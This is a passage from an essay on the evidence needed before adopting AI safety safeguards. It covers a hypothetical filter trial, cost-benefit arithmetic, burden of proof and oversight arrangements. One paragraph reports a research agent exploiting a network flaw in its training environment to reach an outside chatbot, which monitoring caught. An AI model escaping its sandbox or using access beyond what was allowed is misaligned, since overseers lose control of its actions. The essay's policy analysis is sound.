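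To say more, the vendor needs a better study. Imagine that it recruits 80 customer teams, gives half of them the filter at random for three months, and decides in advance that losing up to 3% of completed tasks would be acceptable. Reviewers who don't know which teams have the filter look for harmful actions. Each group attempts about 400,000 tasks. The reviewers find 32 harmful actions without the filter and 10 with it. The vendor could then write:

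"In a three-month randomised trial with 80 customer teams, version 2.1 of our filter reduced harmful agent actions by 69% (95% interval: 36% to 85%). Teams with the filter completed 1% fewer tasks (2.6% fewer to 0.6% more), within the 3% limit we set beforehand. The drop appeared larger for security teams, but too few took part for a reliable estimate. We designed and paid for the trial, and we have published every outcome."

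The interval for harmful actions assumes that the actions were independent. If one badly configured team caused a dozen of the 32, the true uncertainty would be larger, and the vendor should allow for that.

A buyer can now work out whether the filter is worth having. If the teams would otherwise have completed nearly all 400,000 tasks, a 1% loss is about 4,000 tasks. With 22 fewer harmful actions, that is roughly 180 lost tasks for each one prevented. A company whose agents could delete customer records would probably accept that, but one whose agents occasionally send rude emails might not.

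### Who has to prove what?

Standards like these can do harm if people refuse to act until they are met. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) treats evidence as essential but warns that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence partly to delay regulation. The paper recommends that governments start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and disclose risks.

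The objection is especially strong in AI because companies hold so much of the data. Only the developer can run a closed model without its classifiers, count blocked requests or search millions of transcripts for similar incidents. If nobody may restrict a model until a controlled study shows harm, a developer can avoid restrictions by not doing the study. Conversely, a company that sells safeguards, or that benefits when rules burden its smaller rivals, has little reason to find out that a safeguard does nothing.

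A good reply is that the standard should depend on what happens if the decision is wrong, and on how easily someone can undo it. Take a filter that costs a company $20,000 a week in lost work. The company suspects that, without the filter, there is a 5% chance of a $10 million loss during the ten weeks that a proper study would take. Waiting has an expected cost of $500,000, while running the filter for ten weeks costs $200,000. The company should switch it on now, even though the filter will probably turn out to have been unnecessary, and remove it if the study finds no benefit. (This assumes that the filter would prevent the loss entirely. If it would prevent less than 40% of the expected loss, waiting is cheaper.)

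OpenAI did roughly this in September 2026, after a research agent used a flaw in the network settings of its training environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers. One documented case was enough evidence for an eleven-day pause that OpenAI could end at any time, but it wouldn't have been enough for a permanent one.

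Safety interventions also differ in how easily they can be undone. A company can switch off a runtime filter in minutes, but undoing data filtering may require training a new model, so the decision to filter data should require better evidence beforehand. Releasing a model's weights publicly is even harder to undo, because nobody can recall the copies.

OpenAI already sets stricter requirements when the stakes are higher. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it doesn't release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model at the "Critical" threshold, it also requires sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In August 2026, the company planned to revise the framework, according to TechSpot. Monitoring also takes computing power, adding about 20% to what the monitored models use, according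 to an estimate in the same report.

This still leaves open who bears the burden of proof when evidence is missing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) puts it on developers, who should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. Mukundan and colleagues put it on the institution that relies on a claim, partly because the people affected often cannot disprove the claim. Advertising law puts it on the advertiser.

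Developers should have to show that the risk of serious harm is below a stated limit, which depends on how bad the harm would be, but they shouldn't have to prove perfect safety. Nobody can prove that a model will never cause serious harm, and a small company may be unable to afford enough trials to rule out even fairly rare harms. Restrictions also hurt people, such as the biologist whose harmless questions go to a weaker model. Some people therefore think that anyone who wants to restrict a useful product should have to justify the restriction, but these aren't good reasons to excuse developers from showing that the risk is below the limit.

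Small differences in wording can shift the burden of proof. OpenAI has written that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress", which implies that a lack of evidence is a reason to wait. In the same statement, it promises to slow or stop when proceeding "would pose an unacceptable safety risk". Read strictly, this promise would let development continue until someone shows that the risk is unacceptable. The two commitments can therefore lead to opposite decisions when the evidence is unclear.

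A practical compromise is to let a reversible safeguard start on weak evidence but give it an expiry date. Before that date, whoever holds the relevant data has to publish a comparison showing whether the safeguard works and what its drawbacks are. Failing to publish counts against the party holding the data, which removes the incentive to withhold it. A restriction stays in place if the developer that wants it lifted doesn't publish. A company that wants to keep its own safeguard has to let it lapse if it doesn't publish, unless the possible harm is severe enough to justify an extension.

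Someone also has to judge the evidence. An internal advisory group at OpenAI recommends safeguards under the framework. The company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. In November 2026 the company added outside reviewers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and its protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. The publication terms deserve the closest reading, because outside review does little to reassure the public if the company can keep an unfavourable finding private.
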